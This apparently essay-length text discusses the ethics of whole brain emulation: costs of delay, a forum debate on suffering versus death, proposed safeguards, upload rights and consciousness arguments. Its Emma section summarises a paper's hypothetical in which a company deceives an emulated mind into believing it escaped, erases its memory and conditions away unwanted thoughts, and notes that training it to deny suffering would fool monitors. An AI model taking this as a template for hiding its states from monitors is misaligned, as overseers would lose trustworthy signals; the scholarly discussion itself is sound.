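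Forecasts in this field have a poor record. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, reviews attempts to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years and put the chance of a complete simulation by 2020 at 99.8 percent. He left the project in 2012, and Asterisk (2025) reported that the problem was still unsolved. Dalrymple later wrote that he wouldn't have had to cancel if he had started with a million dollars. If he was right, lack of funding had already delayed the work, and a small grant might have prevented that delay.

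The table gives the toll of a ten-year delay for three possible starting dates. The third column assumes that half of the people who die would have received a usable scan. The fourth also assumes a 50 percent chance that uploads are conscious and are the same people who were scanned, so it gives an expected number of lives lost. Both 50 percent figures are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

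| Years of delay | Deaths in those years | If uploading reached half | Expected lives lost at a 50% chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 696 million | 348 million | 174 million |
| 2050–2059 | 967 million | 483 million | 242 million |
| 2091–2100 | 1,216 million | 608 million | 304 million |

The first row is there only for comparison. Even the smallest number in the other two rows is about three and a half times the number of deaths from all causes in 2021, during the Covid pandemic. That year had 69.7 million deaths, the most of any year since 1950. Anyone who proposes a delay has to take a toll that large seriously.

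### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Bostrom (2003) reached far larger numbers in *Astronomical Waste* by counting people who would never get to live. Stars are now giving off energy that a more advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so each year of delay wastes a year's worth of that energy.

He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A computer built around one star could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. A human brain needs about 10<sup>17</sup>, and simulating its surroundings adds little. Each star could therefore run 10<sup>25</sup> minds, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> per second. If each star instead supported 10 billion biological humans, the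 loss would still be more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives per second.

Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because a civilisation capable of settling the supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. But a civilisation that can provide good conditions may not do so for everyone, which is what people who worry about suffering risks fear.

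Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian, meaning someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though the numbers seem to favor extreme haste. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so humanity might never settle the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, and human choices are likely to shift the date of settlement by only years or decades, so the chance of getting there matters much more than the date. Bostrom estimates that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

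If the available resources would last a billion years and go to waste at a steady rate, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of them. That equals the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of losing everything. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one in 100 million. This calculation assumes that failure leaves an empty universe with a value of zero. If failure instead produced as much misery as success would have produced happiness, each percentage point of risk would matter twice as much.

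A supporter of uploading who appeals to trillions of future lives therefore has a strong argument against a permanent ban, but almost none against a careful delay. Those lives depend on whether uploading ever arrives and goes well, and a ten-year delay would lose only a tiny fraction of them.

Speed matters more on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, which gives priority to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms those people, and failing to create more happy people is no loss. If nobody now alive had any real chance of surviving into the age of space settlement, Bostrom thinks reducing existential risk would be one important cause among several, alongside poverty and disease. But he considers it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes below, say, 1 percent. People who survive that long might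 live billions of subjective years in excellent conditions, so even a small chance could be very valuable. Because people must stay alive to benefit, a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh deaths from old age against the danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

UN figures imply a world population of about 9.7 billion in 2050, so the 967 million deaths during a delay from 2050 to 2059 would equal about a tenth of the people alive at its start. If uploading would have saved all of them, someone who cares only about existing people should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about ten percentage points. The standard utilitarian would accept it for a reduction of one in 100 million, so the two could disagree about whether to wait even if they agreed about every danger.

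### The LessWrong exchange

The comments under *Whole Brain Emulation* contain a more extreme case for building it. One reader was surprised that the post treated progress as desirable, and suggested that the lack of it might be good. Another commenter defended emulation as a way to revive people in cryonic storage, whose bodies or heads were frozen after death, though perhaps only once safe AI exists. Someone replied that emulation is a suffering risk in its own right, as well as a danger to AI safety.

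The most determined supporter of uploading in the thread replied that people dwell on the possible horrors and forget the enormous potential benefits. The supporter argued that uploading could save trillions of future lives by ending involuntary death, and that this alone would massively outweigh the risks of extinction and astronomical suffering.

A critic objected on the basis of quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which health economists use to compare treatments by counting a year in full health as 1, a year in poor health as less, and death as 0. The critic argued that it takes fewer resources to make a given number of lives miserable than to make them glorious, so the same computers could hold more miserable lives than good ones. The critic accepted that the benefits of *eventually* building uploads outweigh the extinction risk if only human lives count, uploads count as human, and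 uploading supports human life much more efficiently than anything else could. But without very good accounts of how to avoid both extinction and mass suffering, the critic thought, QALYs couldn't justify building uploads soon rather than after a "Long Reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps.

The supporter then denied that any amount of suffering is worse than permanent death, meaning death after which too little of the brain's information survives for anyone to restore the person. The supporter's reason was that someone tortured for billions of years could still recover if a future technician repaired their mind, while the permanently dead could not. The supporter inferred that suffering risk is irrelevant whenever a technology saves lives, and held that one permanent death is at least as bad as one life of the worst possible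 suffering until the end of the universe. Since about 45 million people a year die permanently, the supporter argued, a Long Reflection would allow half a billion permanent deaths in ten years and half a trillion in a thousand, and nobody should force it on humanity.

Those figures are wrong. The annual figure is too low, which makes the supporter's case look weaker than it is. The lowest yearly total since 1950 was 46.1 million deaths, in 1962, and the total for 2021, when the post appeared, was 69.7 million. The thousand-year figure also contains a multiplication error that makes the case look about eleven times stronger, since 45 million times 1,000 is 45 billion. Even at the 123 million deaths a year projected for 2100, a thousand years would bring 123 billion deaths, and reaching a trillion would take more than 8,000 years.

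One reader was baffled by the supposed equivalence and suspected that almost nobody would share it. The supporter blamed the old habit of describing death as rest or sleep, which makes it sound like a cure for pain. The supporter argued that nobody sane would kill a child to stop the child from being sad, and that a cancer patient in agony should get painkillers and a cure, or cryonic storage until a cure exists. The supporter added that if they ever begged for death, others should treat this as a sign that their brain needed repair.

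The supporter was also accused, in separate comments, of assuming the conclusion and of failing to imagine how bad the worst suffering could be. In reply, the supporter predicted that most, and perhaps all, ethical theories in which some suffering is worse than death are inconsistent, because death is the only state of a brain that enough time and technology could not reverse. A sympathetic commenter agreed with almost all of this but defended people's right to choose death. About a year later, someone else argued that happiness should be added up over time, and that the universe may not last long enough for every sufferer to recover. The supporter thought present physics was too limited for useful predictions about trillions of years, and wanted to postpone the question.

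### How much the resource argument proves

The critic's claim about resources is probably true, but the difference may be small. Bostrom estimates that most of the computing goes into simulating the brain and little into its surroundings, so a pleasant simulated town might need only slightly more computing than a bare cell. Good company also takes computing, but any companions who are uploads count as additional lives.

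The claim also leaves out probability. Suppose the same hardware could hold either one happy life or *r* equally intense miserable ones, and the chance of the miserable future is *p*. Building then has a positive expected value if *p* is less than 1/(1 + *r*). That limit is 50 percent if *r* is 1, 33 percent if *r* is 2, and 9 percent if *r* is 10. Someone who thinks a future of mass misery is very unlikely can therefore accept the critic's point about resources and still want to build, unless they give each miserable life much more weight than a happy one.

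The critic's argument about timing is stronger, though QALYs can measure what a delay would lose. If each of the 967 million people who die between 2050 and 2059 could have had another 1,000 good years as an upload, the delay would lose nearly a trillion QALYs. To make up for that, it would have to make a future with 100 trillion years of misery about one percentage point less likely, if a year of misery counts as −1. It is hard to say whether reflection would reduce the risk that much, but a reduction of that size is far from absurd.

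### Whether death is worse because nobody can repair it

Even if nobody can repair death, it doesn't follow that nothing is worse. Losing a fingertip is permanent, at least with present medicine, while a person might recover completely from ten years of torture, yet almost everyone would give up the fingertip to avoid the torture. The supporter could correctly answer that death takes a person's whole future, which is far more than a fingertip. But then death is terrible because of how much it takes, and that amount can be weighed against an amount of suffering. Many people already judge some states to be worse than death.

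Calling death permanent doesn't close the gap, because that only describes how long it lasts. A theory can also rank some suffering as worse than death without contradicting itself. It can score good years above zero, terrible years below zero and death at zero, then add up the years, though people may dislike the results.

Repair also changes less than the supporter supposes, because restoring a tortured mind to health, and even erasing its memory of the torture, would not undo what happened. It is very hard to accept that a billion years of agony followed by a cure is as good as a billion happy years, but this follows if all that matters is how the person ends up. The later comment proposes instead that a year of agony still counts after it is over. Someone who suffered for a billion years would then need a billion equally good years to compensate for the suffering, or ten billion if each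 year of agony were ten times as bad as a good year is good.

If the universe lasts forever, good years could eventually outweigh any finite period of suffering, but if it doesn't, some people would never have enough of them. The supporter is right that nobody can say with confidence what physics allows trillions of years from now. But that uncertainty also weakens the supporter's promise that every sufferer can recover, because recovery depends on there being enough time.

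There may also be nobody willing to make the repair. "If you live long enough, you can find a way to fix any discomfort" is reasonable advice to a sick person with friends and doctors, but a captive upload has neither the tools nor the permission to fix anything. The captor has both, but could instead use the backups that protect the upload from death to prolong the suffering. The examples of the sad child and the cancer patient show that killing is a terrible response to suffering that somebody can relieve, but they don't settle what to think when nobody will relieve it.

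The supporter's exchange rate equates a permanent death with the worst possible suffering until the end of the universe. Suffering that lasts that long leaves no chance of recovery, so the possibility of repair can't be what makes it more acceptable. The supporter is just asserting that existence in endless agony is no worse than death. People may hold that preference for themselves, and it would be a reason to let them take the risk of uploading, but it is a much poorer reason to expose others to that risk.

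Most victims of a suffering risk from uploading would probably be copies made for work, experiments or cruelty, not people saved from death. A dying person who becomes an upload has at least escaped permanent death, whatever happens next. But nobody would die if the extra copies were never made; there would just be fewer minds. So even if someone believes that no suffering is as bad as death, that belief alone is no reason to ignore the copies' suffering when weighing the risks of uploading against the lives it could save.

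## The case for building it only under safeguards

A society could take a middle course between banning uploads and building them as fast as it can. It could let researchers take each step only when they can tell whether the new emulation is suffering and can stop it if it is. Researchers who had emulated a fly would have to show how they would recognise and respond to distress in an emulated mouse before they made one, even if their scanner was ready. People who might have lived on as uploads would die during the wait, but any suffering in the laboratories should stay small and brief.

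Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect suffering in software. No authority can make every laboratory follow safeguards either, and a single laboratory that ignored them could release an emulation for anyone to copy.

### Treating an emulation like the animal it copies

Sandberg, a supporter of the technology, proposed an early version of the policy. For emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain, his *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) recommends assuming that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge). Under this rule, anything that would be wrong to do to a laboratory mouse would be just as wrong to do to an emulated one.

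A laboratory can follow this rule without solving the problem of consciousness. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg predicts that people will disagree about whether software can suffer and will have no easy way to prove it, so he favors caution. Precautions waste some time and money if the program feels nothing, but without them a laboratory may torture an animal, thousands of times over if it runs many copies.

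The analogy has weak spots. Laws on animal experiments generally allow some pain if the research seems important enough, so the rule would allow the same pain in software. The rule also uses the living animal as a guide to what the emulation might feel, but a badly wired emulation might enter a state that no mouse has ever been in.

To prevent pain, Sandberg suggests giving virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems. A programmer could make the modelled receptors behave as if morphine had reached them. This requires a model that includes receptors, though, and electron microscope images carry little information about them. Painkillers also wouldn't relieve boredom. Gizmodo, reporting on one of Sandberg's talks, adds that simple virtual worlds might be too dull for the animals, so their keepers might have to build richer ones.

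According to Inverse, Sandberg expects the first emulations to be of animals with well-understood nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by vertebrates such as mice. This order would give researchers some practice, because they could compare an emulated mouse with a living one in the same situation and see whether the activity that accompanies pain in the animal also appears in the software. Flies are less useful for this because biologists don't agree on what distress looks like in a fly, or whether flies feel any.

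### Volunteers and damaged emulations

Emulating a human also requires consent. Sandberg compares the destructive scan of a living volunteer to assisted suicide, according to Live Science. A doctor could tell the volunteer that the scan would end their biological life, but could not promise that anyone would wake up afterwards.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first people uploaded be of a suitable age, with no physical brain injury and no mental disorder. If the emulation of such a person were confused or terrified, researchers would know that the copying was at fault. But healthy people also have the most to lose from a scan that kills them. Dying patients would lose much less, though their illness may have changed their brains. Scanning the preserved brain of someone who agreed before death avoids killing anyone, but the donor can no longer say what they would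 have accepted, and may have consented decades earlier.

The volunteer also has to consent on behalf of whoever wakes up as the emulation. An accurate emulation would remember signing the consent form and could tell the researchers whether it wanted to continue, so they should ask it as early as possible. A badly damaged emulation might not understand the question. The form would therefore have to state how many copies the laboratory may run and for how long, which signs of damage require it to end a run, and who decides if the emulation can't.

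Early human emulations may well have something like brain damage. Sandberg thinks people would owe them care, as they do patients with brain damage, and he considers when to stop a distressed emulation and when to store it. Storage has no close equivalent in medicine. A paused program feels nothing, and a later team might be able to repair it, so it is hard to justify letting a distressed emulation run while engineers look for the fault. It is less clear what should happen to the stored emulations afterwards. A laboratory that needed 500 attempts to get one volunteer right would have 499 damaged versions. If each is a person, deleting them is killing, but repairing them all would produce 499 more people with the same memories. Storing them indefinitely costs little, but for the emulations it is no different from death unless someone eventually restarts them.

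Sandberg also asks how fast an emulation has a right to run. The Fudan University simulation ran at about a hundredth of a brain's speed. At that speed, an hour's visit from a relative would last 36 seconds for the upload, and nearly everyone it knew would be dead before it had lived one subjective year. Running too fast would also be isolating. At a thousand times normal speed, an upload would wait nearly 17 subjective hours for a visitor who paused for a minute. A livable speed therefore lets the upload keep up with the people it cares about, unless it chooses otherwise.

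### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Sandberg's rule covers how to treat an emulation, but not how to find out what it feels. In 2022 the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a strategy for finding out, called Access Monitor Prevent.

**Access.** Nobody may create an advanced digital system unless it is *functionally connected* to a normally functioning human, meaning that one could turn into the other through a series of small changes. Each change must preserve how the parts work together, down to the level of detail that determines behaviour, and may replace no more than a tenth of the system. The changes must be possible under the laws of nature, but nobody needs to carry them out. A normally functioning human is a conscious, rational adult without cognitive impairments, psychiatric disorders, mind-altering drugs or brain implants.

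Saad and Bradley argue that if experience changed greatly during such a gradual replacement, a rational person would fail to notice, which they find implausible. They conclude that a connected system, if it is conscious, has experiences broadly similar to the human's. Small differences could remain, such as exactly how red an apple looks, but we can rule out agony without ruling those out. If the system isn't conscious, it can't suffer.

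Researchers then monitor the emulation for functional signs of suffering, including what it says, how it behaves, and any patterns of brain activity that neuroscientists have linked to suffering in people. An emulation should be easier to monitor than a patient, because a program can record the activity of every neuron it models.

To **prevent** suffering, the operators keep the system out of states that bear those marks. They can shield it from whatever would cause the suffering or change how it processes the cause. The strict version of the strategy forbids them from simply deleting the parts of the brain responsible for pain, which is one of Sandberg's two suggestions. The altered system would no longer be functionally connected to a normal human, so the operators would lose their grounds for interpreting its other states.

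### Why emulation might be the safer route

Engineers who write rules by hand or train a neural network on data have no reason to reproduce the organisation of a human brain. If one of their systems were conscious and in agony, nobody would know how to tell. An emulation is designed to copy that organisation. Saad and Bradley therefore conclude that emulation is morally safer than other routes to digital minds, and that developers should prioritise it. They consider emulations excellent candidates for their test, though each one would still have to pass it.

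This is a good argument for preferring emulation if somebody will create digital minds anyway, but it doesn't show that creating emulations is better than creating no digital minds.

Saad and Bradley admit that their strategy has serious limits. The obvious way to check that a system is connected to a human would be to build all the systems in between, but that would mean creating advanced minds before anyone had shown that they were permissible. The connection would have to be proved in theory, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The strategy also forbids minds that are both far more capable than humans and organised differently, which gives developers a strong incentive to ignore it. Saad and Bradley think it could still do some good even if only a few developers adopted it.

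Saad and Bradley consider several ways to relax the strategy. Regulators could accept emulations of people with extraordinary memories, or of people taking drugs that reduce suffering. They could also let engineers enlarge an emulation's memory by 1 percent, test the result, and repeat, which would double the memory after 70 rounds. Or they could allow limited suffering if the emulation's life was worth living and it benefited from the suffering. Most of these changes make the strategy more useful but its readings less certain. Permitting some suffering doesn't make the readings less certain, but Saad and Bradley worry that people would then gradually come to permit terrible suffering.

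Applied to mind uploading, the strict version would turn away some of the people who need uploading most, because someone with severe depression or early dementia doesn't count as normally functioning. It would also have to prevent an upload from grieving for a dead parent, because grief has the functional marks of suffering. Some people would refuse to live on those terms. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that their strategy might need adjusting to respect the autonomy of digital minds, and leave that for later work.

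### Emma

Three years later, the same two philosophers published a much gloomier paper about emulations, *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025). They imagine a company called OpenMind that emulates a human brain in the 2080s. The emulation, Emma, is a composite of scans from thousands of volunteers, so nobody lives on as Emma. Uploading a particular person remains far beyond the company's abilities.

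Emma starts out as an average of many brains and barely functions. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and it takes about another million years to make her coherent. OpenMind then tests whether she would harm people. Its engineers trick her into believing she has escaped, watch what she does, erase her memory, adjust her, and try again. They attach fear and anxiety to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold.

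They also work out how to make her productive. For many office tasks, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, so they keep returning her to that moment. This stage lasts some 10 million subjective years for Emma but less than two calendar years. OpenMind then tests her copies for another 10 billion subjective years before releasing her without restrictions, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

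At 20 watts per mind, the tests on her copies would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than three and a half times what data centres used in 2025. But the time her copies spent in those tests would total less than 1 percent of all the years humans have lived so far.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her thoughts, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any say in the rules she lives under. They then test some obvious remedies and find that most turn out badly.

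| Wrong | Possible remedy | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Keep backups of earlier versions | It creates more Emmas, and someone may delete the backups later |
| Suffering | Detect painful states and block them | Her states may be unlike any that scientists can interpret |
| Deception and brainwashing | Obtain her consent | The training shapes the consent, and she can't know what she is agreeing to while the company deceives her |
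| Exploitation | Pay her | She can't look for other work or easily spend the money |
| Confinement | Give her freedom inside a virtual world | Locking up an innocent person is wrong even in a pleasant prison |
| Stunting | Let her develop her abilities later | The delay still wrongs her, and unlimited growth may be unsafe |
| Having no say | Appoint a welfare officer to defend her interests | The company can't secure her representation in society at large |

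Bradley and Saad also reject making up for the harm by giving emulations pleasure. Buyers tend to choose cheap meat over meat from animals that had good lives, so companies that compensated their emulations would probably lose customers. Giving pleasure to a later copy also does nothing for an earlier one that the company has destroyed. OpenMind might say that a crueller rival would otherwise win the race. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, their fear of a race will create one.

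### What Emma means for the safeguards

The table's second row is the most damaging to Access Monitor Prevent. The strategy relies on knowledge about normal human brains, but Emma spends much of her training in states far outside the normal human range. Early in her development, she would also fail the test for functional connection, because no normal human is organised as she is at that stage. Saad and Bradley's rule would therefore have forbidden her creation. The finished emulation might pass the test, but by then, versions that would fail it would have lived through millions of years.

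A laboratory that followed the strategy would have to get its emulation nearly right before switching it on. The laboratory could learn from animals, test small pieces of a human brain separately, and run the whole emulation for a fraction of a second at a time. That might keep the total suffering very low, but nobody knows how short a run has to be to cause no suffering.

OpenMind also has the wrong incentives. Bradley and Saad point out that it gains from preventing the appearance of suffering, whether or not Emma suffers. An engineer who trained her to say that she enjoys filing taxes would remove a warning sign, perhaps without reducing her suffering. For this reason alone, the monitors shouldn't work for the company that sells the emulation, and they should examine her brain activity as well as her complaints.

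Bradley and Saad say that Emma's story isn't a prediction and that avoiding such wrongs is possible. They deliberately put many kinds of mistreatment into one life, and much of it comes from turning a composite mind into a docile worker. An accurate upload of a consenting adult would already have memories and values, so nobody would need to train it for millions of years. But if generic emulations come first, as Schons expects, the emulations that are hardest to protect will arrive before the ones that could save anyone.

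Doubts about machine consciousness don't remove the moral risk. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give Emma at least a 50 percent chance of being conscious and having interests that matter morally. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that those interests are comparable to a human's below 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, 10 billion subjective years of testing would amount to an expected 100 million years lived by someone who matters as much as a human. They also extend the argument to future systems descended from today's language models. If those systems are less like us, they are less likely to matter morally, but they may suffer in ways nobody can imagine.

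### Rights and locks

If laboratories ever release uploads, society will have to protect them from owners, thieves and governments. The safeguards below prevent different harms, and most fail badly if somebody steals a copy of an upload.

Legal personhood would let an upload own property, sign contracts and sue its captor. Without it, an upload might belong to whoever owned the scan, and Sandberg lists scan ownership as an unsettled issue. Personhood is the main protection against forced labour and legal torture. It would also require new laws about copying. Sandberg gives the example of a contract in which one party is later copied. If an upload with a mortgage becomes two uploads, a court has to decide whether both owe the money. Elections would be a harder problem, because a candidate's supporters could multiply overnight unless the state limited copying or voting.

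A stolen copy would have the same rights, but no court would know it existed. A country that treated uploads as property would also attract owners, who could send their files there in seconds. Bradley and Saad warn that even if Emma had proper representation in some countries, releasing her there could lead to her use in others where she had none.

An upload should probably have the right to refuse to be copied, so that nobody could turn it into an entire workforce against its will. The right should probably not give it power over copies that already exist, because each is a separate person, and an upload that owned its copies could abuse them as easily as a company could. This protection is the easiest to lose. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* emphasises how quickly and exactly software can reproduce when hardware is available. If a thief had enough computers and every copy made another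 each hour, one copy would become more than a million in 20 hours. A single country that declined to punish unauthorised copying could supply copies to the rest of the world.

A legal right to stop running would limit the worst suffering, because no captor could lawfully prolong it. The law could let an upload pause itself at once but require a waiting period before permanent deletion, in case it changed its mind. The right would have to cover every backup, or the operator could load a version from the day before and ask it to keep running. The law would also have to ban altering an upload's wishes, since an operator could otherwise train it never to ask to stop. Even then, a thief could disable the means of stopping in a stolen copy, and an operator in a country without the right would not have to provide one.

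Encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, would protect stored uploads from theft. To guard against a corrupt keeper, a service could split the key among five trustees and require any three of them to cooperate. But a computer normally has to unscramble a mind to run it, and someone with access to the machine might copy it then. Encrypting the other copies would not protect the stolen one. A captor in an uncooperative country could also use encryption to hide evidence of torture.

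Inspecting computer hardware could prevent large hidden populations even after a theft, because running minds takes chips and electricity. If the Fudan University simulation's processors drew 300 watts each, it used about 4 megawatts to run one brain at a hundredth of normal speed, which would be hard to hide. If engineers reached the brain's 20 watts, a thousand uploads would need only as much power as ten electric kettles. A billion would still need 20 gigawatts, more than a third of the average power of all data centres in 2025. Inspectors might therefore find a billion captive uploads but miss a thousand. If a government with large data centres refused inspection, other governments could block chip sales to it, but that would work only until it could make its own.

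Inspectors would also have to check how fast the uploads run. Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that the quantity of conscious experience depends on both the number of copies and their speed, so a cap of a thousand uploads would achieve little if their owner could run each one a million times faster than a brain.

### One authority or many

Rights and locks need someone to enforce them. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski argues that protecting conscious emulations, which he calls sims, depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics. He concludes that competing institutions with several centres of power are more likely to protect sims than a central monopoly.

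A single agency that held the keys to every upload would be an obvious target for thieves, and its victims would have nowhere else to go if it turned cruel. If several hosts competed, an upload that distrusted one could move to another, but this only helps uploads that can leave. Emma doesn't know that she is in a test, and OpenMind has trained her to accept her work. An emulated mouse can't compare hosts at all. Competition among governments could also help abusers, who would choose the country that scrutinized them least.

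A mixed arrangement seems more promising. Uploads could choose among independent hosts and guardians, while every host accepted the same minimum standards and hardware inspections. The guardian would need to be able to speak to the upload privately, and to pause it and move it elsewhere without the host's permission. If the host could refuse, an unhappy upload would be no freer to leave than Emma is.

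Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest several public policies in addition to a moratorium. Governments could forbid designs that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities, pay for research into which systems have interests, and legally protect those that might. They could also tax mistreatment, multiplying a score for how strongly a system shows signs of moral status by a score for how badly its owner treats it. If those scores were 50 percent and 80 percent, the owner would pay 40 percent of the maximum. Owners could pay less by treating the system better or by using a simpler program with no signs of consciousness. The tax would give ordinary companies a reason to avoid mistreatment without requiring proof that their systems feel anything. It would do little about people who obtained their emulations illegally, and Bradley and Saad acknowledge that strict rules might drive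 some buyers to the black market.

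## Whether an upload would be conscious and would be the same person

Rights, inspections and taxes can protect an upload only if it has feelings. For uploading to save a life, the upload must also be the same person who was scanned. Someone could believe that uploads would be conscious but deny that anyone would survive uploading.

| If uploads are | Risk of mass suffering | Existing lives saved | What a destructive scan does to a living person |
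|---|---|---|---|
| conscious, and the same people | real | many | moves them to a computer |
| conscious, but new people | real | none | kills them and creates somebody else |
| not conscious | none | none | kills them and creates nobody |

Doubt about whether uploads would be conscious reduces both the expected number of lives saved and the expected suffering, while doubt about whether they would be the same people reduces only the lives saved. Suppose a ten-year delay from 2050 would deprive 483 million people of the chance to upload. If uploads have an 80 percent chance of being conscious, and a conscious upload has a 50 percent chance of being the original person, the expected loss is 193 million lives. Halving either probability reduces the loss to 97 million, but only halving the chance of consciousness also halves the expected suffering of mistreated uploads.

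Doubting that software can feel is therefore no special reason to support or oppose uploading, but doubting that anyone survives uploading is a reason to hold back. However, if uploads aren't conscious, healthy people who chose a destructive scan would lose the rest of their lives for nothing. And if uploads are conscious but are new people, those who value creating happy lives would still see some benefit in making them.

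### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness. Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, so he sees no reason to assume that only neurons can.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues more positively that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

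He begins by assuming the opposite. Suppose a silicon copy of his brain, called Robot, works exactly as his brain does but feels nothing. Surgeons could turn him into a copy of Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons would have. His experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way, either all at once or gradually.

If consciousness disappeared all at once as neurons were replaced, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich experience and none, and surgeons could switch the experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its replacement back and forth. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature with a jump like that. If the surgeons replaced the neuron piece by piece, a few molecules would make the difference.

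David Chalmers imagines his neurons being replaced one by one with silicon chips that do the same job, until he becomes a fully silicon being he calls Robot. If experience faded along the way, it would be faint for Joe, who is halfway through the process. Watching a basketball game with a headache, Joe would see tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red shirts, and the headache would be only a twinge. But Joe's brain works just as Chalmers's does, so he would still admire the vivid shirts and complain about his head. He would be clear-headed and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case Robot is conscious too.

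The philosopher John Searle, who denies that running a program is enough to make a mind, imagined a grimmer version in which the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers answers that the remaining neurons are doing only what they would have done anyway, so no process in the brain could correspond to the panicked thought "I'm going blind".

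If this argument works, it shows that an upload of this kind feels something, but not that it feels what the original person would have felt. An upload might say it was content while being miserable, which would seriously mislead anyone trying to protect it.

Chalmers's dancing qualia argument addresses that gap. Suppose that Robot sees blue where he sees red, and that the surgeons replace his brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of the ten steps must change his experience noticeably. The surgeons install the chips for that tenth beside the neurons they copy, with a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple he is looking at appears to him to change colour, but he notices nothing because his brain carries on exactly as if nobody had touched the switch.

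Chalmers thinks this is absurd. He adds that if it were possible, it might already be happening to everyone, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time. Saad and Bradley rely on the same reasoning when they propose to monitor emulations for suffering.

### Whether the patient would notice

Both arguments assume that a rational person would notice a large change in their own experience. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) replies that a person's experience could change without the person noticing. He also cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the story assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, the patient's experience would change as the chips went in, whatever the patient said.

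This reply is hard to answer because noticing is one of the brain functions the chips would reproduce, so the patient would report no change whether or not there had been one. Chalmers accepts that running the experiment would be pointless, since everyone knows what the patient would say. He still thinks the report would be hard to dispute. But if both theories predict the same report, it can't be evidence for one over the other.

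Chalmers's remaining argument appeals to ordinary life, where healthy people can generally tell what they are feeling. There are exceptions, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works perfectly. Block objects that Joe's ability to look inward is failing completely, which sounds like an impairment. Calling Joe healthy because his brain is organised like a healthy one assumes that organisation is all that matters.

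In the Fading Qualia Argument, chips gradually replace a patient's brain. Joe is the patient partway through, and Robot is the patient at the end. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) describes how Robot could be unconscious without anyone like Joe being conscious but mistaken about his experience. Mogensen compares the patient to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. It eventually becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, if seeing bright red is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, then adding chips makes it unclear whether the patient still has a brain, and so whether he still sees anything, but the pattern never becomes the one for pale pink.

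Mogensen's account depends on two assumptions, which he calls plausible but controversial. The first is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, though many philosophers find such cases impossible to imagine. The second is that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to the whole pattern of brain activity. Otherwise, the surgeons could replace the visual neurons first and produce someone who hears normally and sees nothing, but insists that they can see.

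Mogensen argues only that Chalmers's argument fails to prove its conclusion, not that silicon minds are impossible. He notes that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger than the dancing qualia argument. This is awkward for anyone who wants to infer an upload's feelings from its activity, because only the dancing qualia argument supports the claim that those feelings would match a human's.

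### The biological objection

Chalmers's principle applies only to a machine that has the brain's organisation. Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that silicon could have it. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so replacement parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to protect themselves from harmful oxygen compounds, so a chip that copied only their signals would leave out some of the reasons they fire.

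The energy used by ordinary computing gives him another reason for doubt. A computer uses energy to correct errors so that a program gives the same result on any machine. Brains probably use too little energy to do that. If they compute at all, their computations may depend on the particular tissue that carries them out, in which case nobody could separate them from it and copy them to a file.

An emulation could also simulate nitric oxide and the oxygen compounds, though this would require a far more detailed model. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts objections to digital consciousness by strength, separating practical difficulties from claims that a digital machine could never be conscious. The need to simulate nitric oxide looks like a practical difficulty.

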